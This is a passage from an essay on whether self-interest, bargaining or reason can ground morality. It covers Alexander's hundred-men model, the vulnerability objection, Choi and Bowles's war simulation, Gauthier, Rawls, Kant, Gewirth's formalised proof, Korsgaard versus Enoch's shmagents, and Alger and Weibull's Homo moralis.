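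The best evidence would be several societies that began with different rules, had little contact, and ended with the same ones. Hunter-gatherers come closest. Binmore relies on anthropologists' reports that groups in Greenland, the Kalahari and the Amazon all share food and prevent anyone from becoming a boss, despite their very different surroundings. The similarity is impressive, but these societies also share a way of life in which there is little to hoard and a discontented member can leave.

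When those conditions changed, so did the rules. Seabright notes that for millennia between the hunter-gatherers and modern industry, societies overwhelmingly accepted very unequal ideas of justice. He suggests that many could do so because they relied on slaves, who could not walk away. These societies may have been stuck in a bad equilibrium that some have now escaped, as a believer in convergence can argue, but calling the equilibrium bad requires a standard other than stability. The recent spread of liberal values is weaker evidence of convergence than the hunter-gatherers are, because modern societies trade with, imitate and sometimes conquer each other, which is also much the way the metric system spread.

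If societies in similar circumstances kept different rules for a long time, with no sign of instability, that would be evidence against convergence. The folk theorem implies that this is possible. Volkov mentions the objection that even the special status of an equal split varies between cultures, and a population with the greedy and modest mix could remain far from equality indefinitely.

Game theory might pick out different moral rules for different species. D'Arms and colleagues looked for evidence that social carnivores divide their prey equally and found none, though they say their survey of lions consisted mostly of nature documentaries. Lions differ greatly in strength, and worker bees are close relatives that mostly don't breed, so the payoffs in their games differ from ours. An intelligent species descended from either might have quite different stable rules. All these species and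 ours could still share a more abstract principle, such as Nash's rule, that gives different results in different circumstances. We could test for this by checking whether agreements shift as the principle predicts when one side's fallback improves.

Suppose the party with the better fallback got more in every society and every species. Eve could accept this as a fact about how bargains turn out and still think that she and Adam ought to meet at location 6.

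## Who is left out when morality rests on mutual advantage?

Eve can bargain with Adam because he does worse if they fail to meet. Someone whose absence would not make him worse off has no such bargaining power. If moral rules are terms that benefit everyone who accepts them, people gain nothing by offering terms to those who can neither help nor harm them.

### One hundred men

In *Cooperation Un-Veiled*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a society of one hundred men, from Mr. 1, the weakest, to Mr. 100, the strongest. They meet in random pairs. The stronger man always wins a fight at no risk to himself, so he can oppress the weaker one, which benefits him and harms his victim. A god enforces every agreement the men make, so nobody has to worry about cheating.

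A ban on zero-sum oppression would forbid acts such as stealing $10, in which the thief gains exactly what the victim loses. Mr. 25 expects to be the stronger man in 25 of every 100 meetings and the weaker in 75. Without the ban, he would gain 25 units and lose 75, so the ban leaves him 50 better off. Mr. 99 would gain 99 and lose 1, so the ban leaves him 98 worse off.

Mr. 99 would still like to ban worse acts. Suppose a man in a bad mood gains 1 by breaking someone's ribs, and the victim loses 100. Over 100 meetings, Mr. 99 gains 99 as an attacker and loses 100 as a victim, so he is slightly better off if nobody does this. In general, Mr. *n* benefits from banning an act if the victim loses more than *n*/(100 − *n*) times what the oppressor gains.

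| | Wants to ban acts that cost the victim more than |
|---|---|
| **Mr. 25** | a third of the oppressor's gain |
| **Mr. 50** | the oppressor's gain |
| **Mr. 75** | 3 times the oppressor's gain |
| **Mr. 99** | 99 times the oppressor's gain |
| **Mr. 100** | (no ban benefits him) |

This suggests that the worse an act is, the more people would sign an agreement to ban it. Everyone except Mr. 100 would sign a ban on breaking ribs, but only the weakest would sign one that stopped a starving man from stealing a rich man's bread. Alexander thinks real power works a bit like this. He once worked for a doctor whose morning meeting usually lasted until ten. The doctor still expected him at nine every day, to avoid having to wait for him on the rare days when the meeting ended on time.

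But every agreement on the scale fails. Mr. 50 can see that nobody stronger than him will sign the ban on theft. Only stronger men can rob him, so signing would stop him from stealing without protecting him. He refuses, which puts Mr. 49 in the same position, and so on down to Mr. 2. The ban on breaking ribs fails in the same way, starting with Mr. 99, who wants protection only from Mr. 100, who won't sign. Even the second-weakest man has no reason to promise not to beat up the weakest.

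Alexander calls this "a stupid result" and compares it to the way cooperation unravels when both players know which round is the last. His argument is harder to escape than that comparison suggests, because the men can't save the agreement by making each signature conditional on the rest. In any group of signatories, the strongest gives something up and gets nothing, since none of the others could have hurt him anyway.

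### Bribes, lucky punches and alliances

The result depends partly on the men having nothing to trade. If they could pay each other, a man who stood to lose 100 from broken ribs could give Mr. 100 a payment of 2 to leave him alone, and both would be better off. The beatings would stop, but Mr. 100 would collect protection money. Payment wouldn't stop zero-sum theft, because the victim would have to pay as much as he stood to lose.

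The result also depends on the assumption that the stronger man always wins. Alexander suggests a variation in which a man's chance of winning is his strength divided by the combined strength of both men. If every meeting leads to a fight and the winner oppresses the loser, Mr. 100 beats Mr. 50 only two times in three and wins about 69 per cent of his fights overall. He would then prefer a general ban to none if the victim's loss is more than about 2.3 times the oppressor's gain. A ban on zero-sum theft still unravels, since the strongest signatory would win more than half his fights with each of the others.

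Mr. 100 can often gain more by choosing whom to make peace with than by accepting a general ban on oppression. If oppression harms the victim twice as much as it benefits the oppressor, Mr. 100 benefits from peace only with men stronger than Mr. 50. The fifty strongest men could make a treaty among themselves that benefits them all and leaves Mr. 100 free to attack the other fifty. Uncertainty gives him a reason to respect people who might hurt him, but the weakest are the least likely to hurt him.

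Alliances can protect the weak better. If strengths add up, the fourteen weakest men together can beat Mr. 100. Alexander notes that kings behave better when they fear being overthrown. But the powerful can also form alliances, and the thirty strongest men together are stronger than the other seventy. Alexander suggests that nobody could be sure of ending up on the winning side, so everyone would be more willing to accept rules against oppression. This is plausible when alliances keep changing, but less so when they are based on something like race or caste, because people then know in advance which side they will be on.

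### Those with nothing to offer

In 1751 Hume imagined a similar case, in which we live among creatures that can reason but are too weak to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought humanity would require us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice. He said this was plainly our relation to animals, and that Europeans had been tempted to see the Indians of America the same way and had abandoned justice and even humanity in dealing with them. Gauthier likewise accepts in *Morals by Agreement* that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit.

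Eggers, in *A challenge to contractarianism*, considers whether such theories exclude small children and comatose patients because they can't make agreements. He replies that the agreement in Gauthier's theory is purely hypothetical, so nobody needs to be able to make one. The main difficulty is that even a hypothetical agreement must benefit both sides. For example, a farmer can imagine exactly what a pig would ask for in a negotiation and still gain nothing by agreeing to it.

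People who will live in the year 2300 can't reward or punish anyone alive now. One reply is that generations overlap, so parents who want their children's help in old age have a reason to leave them a decent world, and the children will have the same reason when they become parents. This covers harms that appear within a lifetime or so, but it gives a factory owner much less reason to worry about buried waste that will leak in three hundred years.

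Conquered people can usually work, so their conquerors can gain from them, but they may gain more by force than by trade. In *Morality as coordination vs altruism*, Raemon gives the example of a tribe that steals its neighbours' sheep, then realizes it might gain more by trading with them. An empire that benefits from slavery may have no such reason to stop. Raemon notes that freed slaves are sometimes more productive, but that in other cases people have stopped exploiting the powerless out of empathy or principle.

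Philosophers call the general problem the vulnerability objection. Eriksson (2022) explains in *Sharing with the vulnerable?* that if justice requires sharing only with people who add more to the benefits of cooperation than they take out, no one else has a claim of justice. Vanderschraaf (2011) tries to answer this objection in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, and later developed a model in which helping the vulnerable becomes a stable convention.

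For example, suppose ten farmers get 2 each a year by helping one another, and would get 1 each alone. Their neighbour Clara is too ill to work, so each farmer gives 0.2 a year to feed her, and they all refuse to help any farmer who doesn't contribute. A farmer who keeps his 0.2 then gets 1 instead of 1.8 in every later year. If he cares enough about the future, it is in his interest to feed Clara even though she can do nothing for him.

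This shows that self-interested people can sustain a practice of helping the vulnerable. But the farmers would each get 2 instead of 1.8 if they all stopped feeding Clara and kept helping each other. Sugden argues in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection* that such a convention is therefore not mutually advantageous. He thinks it creates duties of humanity but not of justice on Hume's theory. The farmers could also sustain the opposite convention, in which they refuse to help anyone who feeds Clara.

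*Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* distinguishes the charge that such a theory can't protect the vulnerable from the charge that it protects them only if circumstances happen to favour them. A single model in which the vulnerable are protected is enough to answer the first charge. The second is more damaging to an absolute morality, because whether Clara ought to eat would depend on which convention her neighbours happened to have.

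### Kindness at home and war abroad

Evolution may have made people hostile to outsiders by the same process that made them generous to their own group. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, simulated 20 groups of foragers, each with 26 members per generation. Each member was either altruistic or not, and either parochial (hostile to other groups) or tolerant. Altruists gave up 0.01 to create a benefit of 0.02 that the whole group shared, so each got back less than a tenth of what they gave up. Parochial people missed out on the gains that tolerant people got from peaceful contact with tolerant members of other groups.

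Within each group, selection therefore worked against both traits. But groups with many parochial people often had hostile encounters, some of which led to war. Only parochial altruists fought, and 14 per cent of the fighters on each side died. The group with more fighters could win, kill some of the losers and replace them with its own offspring. Evenly matched groups tended to avoid war, so parochial altruists mostly fought and beat groups that had fewer of them.

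The population spent most of its time near one of two states. In the peaceful state, only 4 per cent of people were parochial altruists and 24 per cent of encounters between groups were hostile. In the warlike state, two-thirds were parochial altruists and three-quarters of encounters were hostile. Neither altruism nor parochialism would have survived alone. The warlike state required 3.6 per cent of the population to die in war each generation, less than a third of one estimate for early humans.

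Choi and Bowles say they have shown only that a genetic tendency to be warlike could have evolved with altruism, not that one exists. In *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025) report that most scholars now find the genetic version of the model implausible. In five studies with 1,121 participants, they tested whether the model might describe how culture or experience changes people's preferences.

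Their results were mixed. Among fans of two rival German football clubs, altruism and parochialism each helped predict who would pay to benefit their own side at the other's expense. Among the Nyangatom of Ethiopia, people living near hostile neighbours were more altruistic towards their own group than people living further away, but no more parochial. In the German and American samples, more altruistic people tended to be less parochial. Generosity within a group evidently doesn't have to come with hostility to outsiders, although it may have under the conditions Choi and Bowles simulated.

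Hutchins finds the same combination in moral traditions. In *Morality as cooperation part I*, he sums up much of human morality as loyalty to the group and respect for its other members, and notes that societies have glorified violence against outsiders in war. The third part of his essay explains how a universal group can split even if nobody starts out hostile. When people deal mostly with members of their own subgroup, they have little to gain by cooperating with anyone else, so the subgroups are left competing. He considers this the main cause of wars and atrocities throughout history, and fears that AI systems and humans could split in the same way.

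Hutchins proposes trade, to make groups depend on each other, and governments that can negotiate for their members. He admits that both remedies work less well when one group is much stronger than the others or can manage without them. His example is European settlers in the Americas, who had far more power than the people already there and little interest in trading with them.

Fabiano and Caleiro argue in *What Got Us Here Won't Get Us There* that a tolerant group will always lose to a group of parochial altruists. A reader replied that tolerant groups form alliances more easily, so many of them together could defeat any parochial group. This criticism is fair, and it also applies to Choi and Bowles's simulation, because groups there meet only in pairs. But an alliance formed for defence has no self-interested reason to admit people who can't help defend it.

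### Gauthier's proviso

Gauthier tries to prevent the strong from bargaining with what they have taken by force. His proviso, adapted from John Locke, forbids people to better their own position by making someone else worse off than that person would have been without them. They may make someone worse off only to avoid becoming worse off themselves. Before bargaining begins, each side must give up any gains made by breaking this rule, which changes the disagreement point and therefore what counts as a fair agreement.

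He illustrates this with masters who offer to stop coercing their slaves if the slaves will go on serving them willingly. Suppose a master gets 5 a year after spending 2 on guards, and his slave gets 1. Without the guards they would have 8 to share, so the master proposes 6 for himself and 2 for the slave. Both would gain. But if they had never met, the master would have got 3 and the slave 4. Equal gains from that starting point would give the master 3.5 and the slave 4.5.

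Gauthier argues that the slave has no reason to keep the master's agreement. Once the guards have gone, the slave can walk away and get 4. A master who wants willing cooperation must therefore offer terms that people would accept without coercion. This argument is good if the master can't bring the guards back. If he can, he will keep his slaves, because he gets 5 by force and would get only 3.5 under the proviso. The rule against profiting from force is a good one, but applying it to this master requires a moral premise that doesn't follow from his interests.

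The proviso also does little for those whom mutual advantage leaves out. Gauthier applies it among people who expect to cooperate. Even if we applied it to everyone, it wouldn't require the farmers to feed Clara, because she would also starve if they didn't exist. The proviso is even harder to apply to farm animals and future generations, since most of them would never exist without us.

### Behind the veil of ignorance

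Rawls's veil of ignorance protects the weak by having everyone choose rules without knowing who they are. If Alexander's hundred men had to choose rules before learning their numbers, each would expect to win half of his encounters. They would all agree to ban any act that harms the victim more than it benefits the oppressor, and the agreement would hold because nobody would know that he was Mr. 100.

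But people behind the veil may disagree about which society to choose. Suppose that in one society half the people get 9 and half get 2, while in another everyone gets 4.

| | Better-off half | Worse-off half | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unequal society** | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 2 |
| **Equal society** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The economist John Harsanyi proposed in the 1950s that people behind the veil should assume they have an equal chance of being anyone. They would then choose the unequal society, because its average payoff is higher. If someone objects that this is too risky, Harsanyi can reply that the payoffs already reflect how people feel about risk, so extra caution would count those feelings twice.

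Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that they should compare the worst positions, which favours the equal society. He assumed that people behind the veil don't know the odds, and he pointed out that they are choosing the terms of their whole lives and can't try again if it goes badly. (Rawls compared shares of goods such as income and liberty, not payoffs like these, but the reasoning is similar.)

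If only a quarter of the unequal society got 9, its average would fall to 3.75, and Harsanyi would choose the equal society too. So it matters whether people know how many would get 9. Rawls's rule seems too cautious in other cases, since it would prefer 4 for everyone to a society in which half get 100 and half get 3.9. Self-interest can't settle the dispute until someone decides what people behind the veil know and how they should treat risk.

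Using Rawls's veil of ignorance also requires deciding who the people behind it could turn out to be. If they could turn out to be pigs, they would choose different rules for farms. Rawls's theory covers justice among those who can have a sense of justice, so it excludes pigs.

The larger problem is that nobody is actually behind a veil. Alexander's king knows he is a king and wants to keep oppressing people. Likewise, someone who has 9 in the unequal society would lose 5 by moving to the equal one. He has a reason to ignore his position only if he accepts that it shouldn't count in his favour. That is a moral premise, and Rawls never claimed to derive it from self-interest.

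### Could the strong become weak?

Real people are uncertain about their future, which gives even a selfish person some reason to protect the weak. Suppose Mr. 100 expects to keep his strength for 90% of his remaining encounters and to have a random rank for the rest. If the stronger man always wins, Mr. 100 benefits from a general ban on acts that harm the victim more than 19 times as much as they benefit the oppressor. If he expects a random rank half the time, the threshold falls to 3 times.

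This argument needs only self-interest, not a moral premise, and it supports real institutions. A healthy worker may be glad to pay for disability benefits because she could have an accident next year. But a cheaper scheme that covered only people who had once worked would protect her just as well. She knows she wasn't born disabled and won't become a pig, so she has no need to insure herself against either. A king can also spend his money on bodyguards instead of justice, and the safer they make him, the less reason he has to care about his subjects.

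### Sympathy

Most people protect infants and animals because they care about them, rather than for their own advantage. Hume's answer to the case of the powerless creatures relied on this kind of feeling, and Gauthier's theory lets people act on it. Such feelings can even affect people who don't share them. If Clara's sister is a valuable worker and refuses to cooperate with anyone who lets Clara starve, a selfish farmer has a reason to help feed Clara.

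Cohen (2016), in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, argues that theories like Gauthier's can include more beings than Gauthier or the theories' critics have supposed. He thinks they can justify equal moral standing for humans in some respects, and enough standing for many animals to require that they be treated decently. He also accepts that some beings may have more standing than others.

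Protection that depends on other people's affection is likely to be uneven. If Clara had no sister and her neighbours disliked her, nobody would defend her interests. Many influential people care about dogs and few care about pigs, though a pig may suffer just as much. Hutchins observes that people donate more when they see a picture of one starving child than when they hear that a million children are starving.

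Sympathy adds no moral premise if it is just something people feel. People who care about Clara ought to feed her, but this "ought" is only hypothetical. To say that her neighbours ought to feed her even if they don't care about her and nobody would punish them for letting her starve, we need a reason that doesn't come from their interests or feelings.

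## Can reason alone supply a moral principle that binds everyone?

According to step 4, a principle of reason extends moral rules to everyone, including Clara. Such a principle, which Kant thought he had found, would apply to anyone who can think, even a master strong enough to keep his slaves forever.

### Kant's test

In 1785 Kant imagined a man who needs money and can get it only by promising to repay it, which he knows he can't do. The man is acting on roughly this rule: "When I need money, I will borrow it and promise to repay it, although I know I never will." Kant then asks the man to imagine a world in which everyone acts on this rule. Lenders there would not believe such promises, so nobody could borrow money by making one. The man can't consistently want both to carry out his plan and to live in that world, because his plan works only if most people don't follow the rule.

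Kant objects that the man who makes a false promise relies on a practice that his own rule would destroy if everyone followed it, so he is making an exception for himself. Universal false promising would also have bad results, but Kant's objection does not depend on them.

Kant has a weaker test for rules that everyone could follow. A rich man who never helps anybody can imagine a world where nobody helps. Kant thought the man still couldn't want to live in it, since he might need help one day. But this depends on what the man wants. If he would rather go without help than give any, his wishes don't conflict.

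Hutchins uses a different test under the same name. He asks whether allowing everyone to perform an act would help or hinder other agents in pursuing their aims. If anyone could kill whoever stood in their way, most agents would achieve less, so he concludes that killing is wrong. He calls the paperclip-making agent's code inconsistent for this reason.

It is hard to find the inconsistency in permitting murder. A false promise works only if people trust promises, but a murder works just as well in a world full of murderers. That world would be violent and poor, but it is possible, and an agent that expected to win its fights might prefer it. Hutchins's test measures whether a permission is good for the group. This is a sensible standard, but an agent that cares only about paperclips can ignore it without contradicting itself.

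### Consistent and cruel

The philosopher R. M. Hare, who built his ethics on universalisability, admitted that a fanatic could pass the test. A Nazi might sincerely believe that if he himself turned out to be Jewish, he too should die. His principle is monstrous, but he applies it to everyone, including himself. Hare thought such people were rare, because most of us give up a cruel principle once we vividly imagine being its victim. But this reply depends on human psychology, and an agent with a different psychology might not be moved.

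The test can also condemn innocent behaviour. A woman does nothing wrong if she shops at seven in the morning to avoid crowds. But if everyone adopted her rule, the shop would be crowded at seven and her plan would fail, just as the false promise would.

The verdict also depends on how we describe the act. Kant's borrower could say that his rule is to make a false promise only when he needs exactly £417 on the third Tuesday in May. If everyone followed that rule, lenders would hardly notice. Kant's defenders reply that this isn't the rule he is acting on, since he would also lie for a different sum or on a different day. This reply rules out invented details, but some people really do act on rules with offensive details. A slave owner may act on the rule "Enslave foreigners captured in war" and accept that foreigners would be entitled to enslave him if they captured him.

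Hutchins runs into this problem with the trolley cases. He approves of diverting the trolley but condemns pushing the large man off the footbridge. He says there would be chaos if people could kill whenever they thought it would make the world better. But "killing someone to make the world better" describes the diversion equally well. Hutchins says that the person at the switch has to choose, and that an innocent person will die either way. Both are also true of the person on the footbridge. There may be an important moral difference between pushing and diverting, but we have to know what it is before we can write it into the rule we test.

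Finally, a thief can decline to take the test. If he says that he *ought* to steal, he implies that anyone in his position ought to, including someone who wants to rob him. But he can take what he wants, and want others to leave his things alone, without saying that anyone ought to do anything. These wishes are selfish, but they don't contradict each other. To bind him, an argument would have to show that he accepts some "ought" just by acting.

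### Gewirth's argument

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to show exactly this in *Reason and Morality* (1978). As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* explains, he starts with someone who acts for a purpose. It can be any purpose, even a burglar's. The agent then reasons in the first person:

1. I act for a purpose that I have chosen.
2. So I regard this purpose as good, at least in the sense that it is worth pursuing.
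3. Whatever my purposes are, I need freedom and well-being to achieve them.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods, and I must have them.
5. So other people ought not to interfere with them.
6. So I have a right to them.
7. I claim this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
8. So all agents have the same right.

Freedom here means controlling one's actions through one's own informed and unforced choice, so coercion, deception and addiction can all take it away. Well-being includes the basic requirements of action, such as life, health and food. It also includes whatever maintains an agent's abilities, such as not suffering theft or broken promises, and whatever increases them, such as education and income.

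Gewirth calls his conclusion the Principle of Generic Consistency. It requires each agent to respect other people's rights to freedom and well-being as well as her own, and to help those who can't secure these goods for themselves if she can do so without a comparable loss. Clara is too ill to work, but she has purposes like anyone else. If Gewirth is right, she is entitled to food however little her neighbours need her, whereas no theory of mutual advantage could guarantee her that.

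Each step of Gewirth's argument is a claim that an agent supposedly has to accept to avoid contradicting herself. He doesn't claim to derive rights directly from facts about agents. Strictly, then, he concludes only that every rational agent must *believe* that all agents have these rights. Gewirth responds that what a rational agent ought to do is what she is rationally justified in thinking she ought to do. This seems fair, because someone who couldn't deny a principle without contradicting herself would have no consistent way to reject it. The dispute is over whether denying Gewirth's principle involves a contradiction.

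### What the computer checked

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, translated the argument into a formal language and checked it with Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows logically from the stated premises. They proved that each agent, from its own standpoint, has a right to its freedom and well-being. In April 2019 they added a stronger theorem, that from each agent's standpoint *every* agent has this right.

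In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) wanted to show that computers can handle complicated ethical theories. They chose Gewirth's partly because another researcher had proposed it as a safeguard for advanced AI, and they say they were not trying to defend it or compare it with its rivals.

They also used a program called Nitpick to check that the premises are consistent, because any conclusion follows from contradictory premises. Nitpick looks for a model, an imaginary situation in which all the premises are true together. It found one with a single individual and two possible worlds.

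Gewirth's argument was not valid as he had stated it. In plain words, the main premises that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to add are these:

- Anyone who is an agent is essentially an agent. (It follows that agents can recognise each other as agents.)
- If an agent regards something as necessarily good, and it is possible, then it ought to be so.
- If something ought to be so, then it ought to be possible.
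- Something is not actually possible exactly when somebody is interfering with it.

The premise about interference is too strong. It implies that if a drought makes it impossible for a farmer to eat, somebody is interfering with her. This flaw looks fixable.

The premise about goodness is more important. In the comments to their published proof, *Theory GewirthArgument*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call it the weakest premise they could find that makes the argument work. It is meant to express the idea that agents seek what they regard as good. If I consider my freedom and well-being necessary, then I ought to pursue them. They call this an instrumental obligation, which makes it a hypothetical ought. But their symbol for "ought" represents only what ought to be the case, not who ought to bring it about or for whose sake. A few lines later, the same symbol expresses an obligation on other people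 not to interfere, which is all the formal definition of a right requires. The computer accepts the inference because the symbols match, but it can't check whether one symbol should stand for both kinds of ought.

The same premise also applies to whatever *any* agent regards as necessarily good, so even from the burglar's standpoint a householder's well-being ought to be secure, because she needs it. An egoist would accept at most a version about his own well-being. The added premise therefore already lets one agent's needs count from another agent's standpoint, although Fuenmayor and Benzmüller are right that they generalise from "I" to all agents by logic alone, without a universal moral principle.

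Anyone who accepts all the premises of a valid proof must also accept its conclusion. But validity doesn't settle whether to accept the conclusion or reject a premise. An egoist who denies that he has duties to other people can use a proof of such duties to find the premise he should reject.

### From "I must have this" to "I have a right to it"

Gewirth's critics have concentrated on the stage of his argument where the agent claims rights. Beyleveld's book-length defence, *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality*, has three chapters on objections to that stage and only one each on the stages before and after it.

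A boxer must stay conscious to win. He guards his head and hopes his opponent will miss, but he doesn't think his opponent has a duty not to hit him. Similarly, a burglar can regard his freedom as indispensable and run from anyone who tries to arrest him, without thinking the police have a duty to let him go.

Gewirth replies that an agent who denied having the right would be accepting that other people may take away what she must have, and that she can't accept this. But "accept" can mean being content with something or agreeing that it is permissible. The burglar isn't content to go to prison, but he can agree that nobody has a duty to leave him free. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre similarly objected that claiming a right is quite different from claiming a need, because a right implies that others owe one something. He thought claims to rights make sense only where people already share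 rules about what they owe each other.

In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, Gewirth explains that the agent at first claims the right only prudentially, to protect her own interests. It becomes a moral right when consistency makes her grant it to others. This makes it easier to see how she could claim the right, but harder to see how the claim could restrain her. Suppose that when the burglar says others ought not to lock him up, he means only that prison would be bad for his purposes. To be consistent, he has to admit that a burglary would be bad for the householder's purposes, which he already knew. If he means instead that others have a reason to leave him alone whatever their own purposes are, he does have to grant the householder the same protection and stay out of her house. But being an agent doesn't force him to claim that much.

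*If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights*, a recent restatement of Gewirth's argument for general readers, claims that many philosophers, including MacIntyre and Bernard Williams, misrepresented him. Some critics may have done so, but the argument still needs an "ought" that is weak enough that every agent must claim it and strong enough to give other people reasons. The prudential "ought" meets only the first requirement.

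### Korsgaard's agents and Enoch's shmagents

Christine Korsgaard also starts from agency, but she focuses on the human ability to reflect. A teacher who wants to cancel her morning class can step back and ask whether this desire gives her a reason to do it. To answer, she relies on some idea of who she is, such as a teacher or a friend, that makes some acts seem worth doing. She could give up teaching, but she couldn't give up every such identity and still have reasons to do anything. Korsgaard argues that the teacher needs reasons because she is human, a creature who has to decide which desires to act on. So if the teacher values anything, she must value her own humanity, and Korsgaard thinks this commits her to valuing the humanity of others.

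Korsgaard later argued that an agent has to act on principles that make her a single person rather than a collection of impulses. She compares actions to houses. A house is for shelter, so one that lets in the rain is a bad house, whatever its owner thinks. She thinks an immoral act is likewise defective as an action, because it fails to make the agent a single person, which is what actions are for.

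David Enoch replied in 2006 that even if agency has such standards, they don't settle what anyone has reason to do. He imagines a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but doesn't care about the standards that define agency. When the shmagent is told that his behaviour doesn't qualify as action, he says he is happy with it anyway. Two children who push chess pieces around a board as they please are breaking the rules of chess, but they aren't making a mistake unless they have a reason to play chess. Enoch thinks that breaking the standards of agency is likewise a mistake only if we have a reason to be agents.

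However, people can't stop being agents as easily as they can stop playing chess. Someone who asks why he should be an agent is already looking for reasons, which is what agents do. This is a good answer to the idea that we could stand outside agency and choose whether to join. But being unable to leave something doesn't give it authority, just as being unable to leave a criminal gang doesn't give a man a reason to be a good gangster.

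Other defenders think Enoch asks for too much. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that philosophers on both sides have exaggerated the objection's force because they misunderstood the source of the authority. According to *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. This seems right, because a promise can give someone a reason to keep it even if she had no good reason to make it.

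But we still have to know which standards are part of being an agent. A careful poisoner deliberates, chooses effective means and carries out a complicated plan. If he counts as an agent, those standards seem to permit poisoning. If he doesn't, "agent" has acquired a moral meaning, and we would still have to show why he should want to be one.

Korsgaard also has to get from valuing one's own humanity to valuing other people's. She argues that reasons are public by nature, like the meanings of words. If a stranger shouts that you are standing on his foot, you can't treat his words as mere noise. But you can understand that he has a reason to want you to move without having any reason of your own to move. To get from his reason to yours, Korsgaard needs something like the step that Gewirth's critics reject.

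### Does a binding principle have to persuade everyone?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, gave a general reason to expect such arguments to fail. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), he points out that a mind is a physical system, so if one mind accepts an argument, another could reject it. He imagines a mind in which a certain transistor outputs +3 volts when it accepts an argument. We could build a nearly identical mind in which a little grey man climbs out of a trapdoor at that moment and sets the output to −3 volts. However good an argument is, whether it compels a mind depends on how that mind processes it.

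Yudkowsky's point is a good reply to anyone who hopes that every sufficiently intelligent being will be persuaded to be moral, but it doesn't show that there are no moral truths. *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* (2013) observes that the point applies equally to logic and physics. Some possible minds accept "If A then B" and "A" but refuse to infer "B". Others expect whatever has happened most often to be least likely to happen again, and the past failures of this way of thinking only make them more confident that it will work next time. The earth is billions of years old even though some possible mind would reject all the evidence for it.

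Realists can say the same about murder. In Yudkowsky's dialogue *Is Morality Given?*, Subhan describes Space Cannibals, who always keep their oaths but kill for fun. No fact or argument could persuade them that killing is wrong. Obert, the other character, insists that they are mistaken and guesses that they have "a bad axiom". Subhan asks how Obert can tell that the bad axiom isn't ours. Obert has no good answer, but that doesn't show he is wrong. Yudkowsky says that neither character speaks for him. The blog post *Two Dogmas of LessWrong* defends a similar realism, holding that torturing infants for fun would be wrong even if everyone approved of it.

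So a moral principle could bind every agent without persuading every agent. But step 4 needs a principle of *reason*, meaning one that nobody can reject without reasoning badly. A mind that refuses to learn from experience reasons badly in an obvious sense, because it will keep making false predictions and so will usually fail at whatever it is trying to do. An agent that ignores universalisability, however, may predict everything correctly and succeed.

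A reader of the 2013 post distinguished arguments that would convince even a rock, which don't exist, from arguments that would convince any sufficiently sane and intelligent mind. The reader thought that any such mind would eventually accept modern physics, but that an intelligent paperclip maker would never come to value life. When someone asked whether a paperclip maker with false beliefs about morality could count as sane, another reader answered that it knows what is moral but doesn't care. If such an agent is possible, realists can still say that it acts wrongly, but not that better reasoning would change how it acts. The authority of their principle then has to come from moral truth and not from reason alone.

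### Does evolution favour Kantian agents?

Even if reason doesn't force anyone to ask what would happen if everyone acted alike, evolution might have produced creatures who ask it. The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull proposed a model of this in 2013, which Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists*, explain and criticise. Alger and Weibull's imaginary person, *Homo moralis*, cares partly about her own payoff and partly about what she would get if the other player did the same as she does. Write π(*x*, *y*) for the payoff from playing *x* against someone who plays *y*. *Homo moralis* chooses *x* to maximise

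(1 − *k*) π(*x*, *y*) + *k* π(*x*, *x*),

where *k* is the weight she puts on everyone's acting alike. At *k* = 0 she is selfish, and at *k* = 1 she considers nothing except what would happen if both players did the same. Hofstadter's superrational players also consider this, but only because they expect the others to choose as they do. *Homo moralis* has no such expectation.

With the soldiers' payoffs, she values her options as follows.

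| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **She cooperates** | 2(1 − *k*) + 2*k* = 2 | 0(1 − *k*) + 2*k* = 2*k* |
| **She defects** | 3(1 − *k*) + 1*k* = 3 − 2*k* | 1(1 − *k*) + 1*k* = 1 |

If the other player cooperates, cooperating is at least as good for her as defecting when 2 ≥ 3 − 2*k*. If the other player defects, cooperating is at least as good when 2*k* ≥ 1. Both conditions simplify to *k* ≥ 1/2. Above that value she cooperates even with someone she knows will defect, which Gauthier's constrained maximiser would never do.

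Selection can favour *Homo moralis* when individuals tend to meet their own type. Suppose nearly everyone cooperates, and a rare defector meets another defector with probability *s* and a cooperator otherwise. The defector averages 3(1 − *s*) + *s*, or 3 − 2*s*, while cooperators get 2. Defectors therefore spread if *s* is below 1/2 and die out if it is above. *Homo moralis* values defection by the same formula, with *k* in place of *s*. If her *k* equals *s*, she already chooses whatever would be best for a rare newcomer, so newcomers can't do better by choosing something else. Alger and Weibull's main result is that, under certain conditions, evolution favours exactly this value of *k*.

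This result gives little support to a principle that binds everyone. If like meets like only because relatives interact, *s* is the same as relatedness. Full siblings are then just at the threshold for cooperating in this game, and first cousins, at 1/8, are far below it. For strangers who meet at random, *s* is 0 and evolution favours selfishness. The model predicts that people will be Kantian towards their own kind, which is compatible with harming outsiders.

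### Kantians and altruists

In the prisoner's dilemma, *Homo moralis* behaves exactly like an altruist who gives the other player's payoff weight *k*. If the other player cooperates, the altruist values cooperating at 2 + 2*k* and defecting at 3. If the other player defects, she values them at 3*k* and 1 + *k*. In both cases she cooperates when *k* is at least 1/2, as *Homo moralis* does. So even if people cooperate in this game out of moral concern, we can't tell whether they are asking what would happen if everyone did the same or are being kind.

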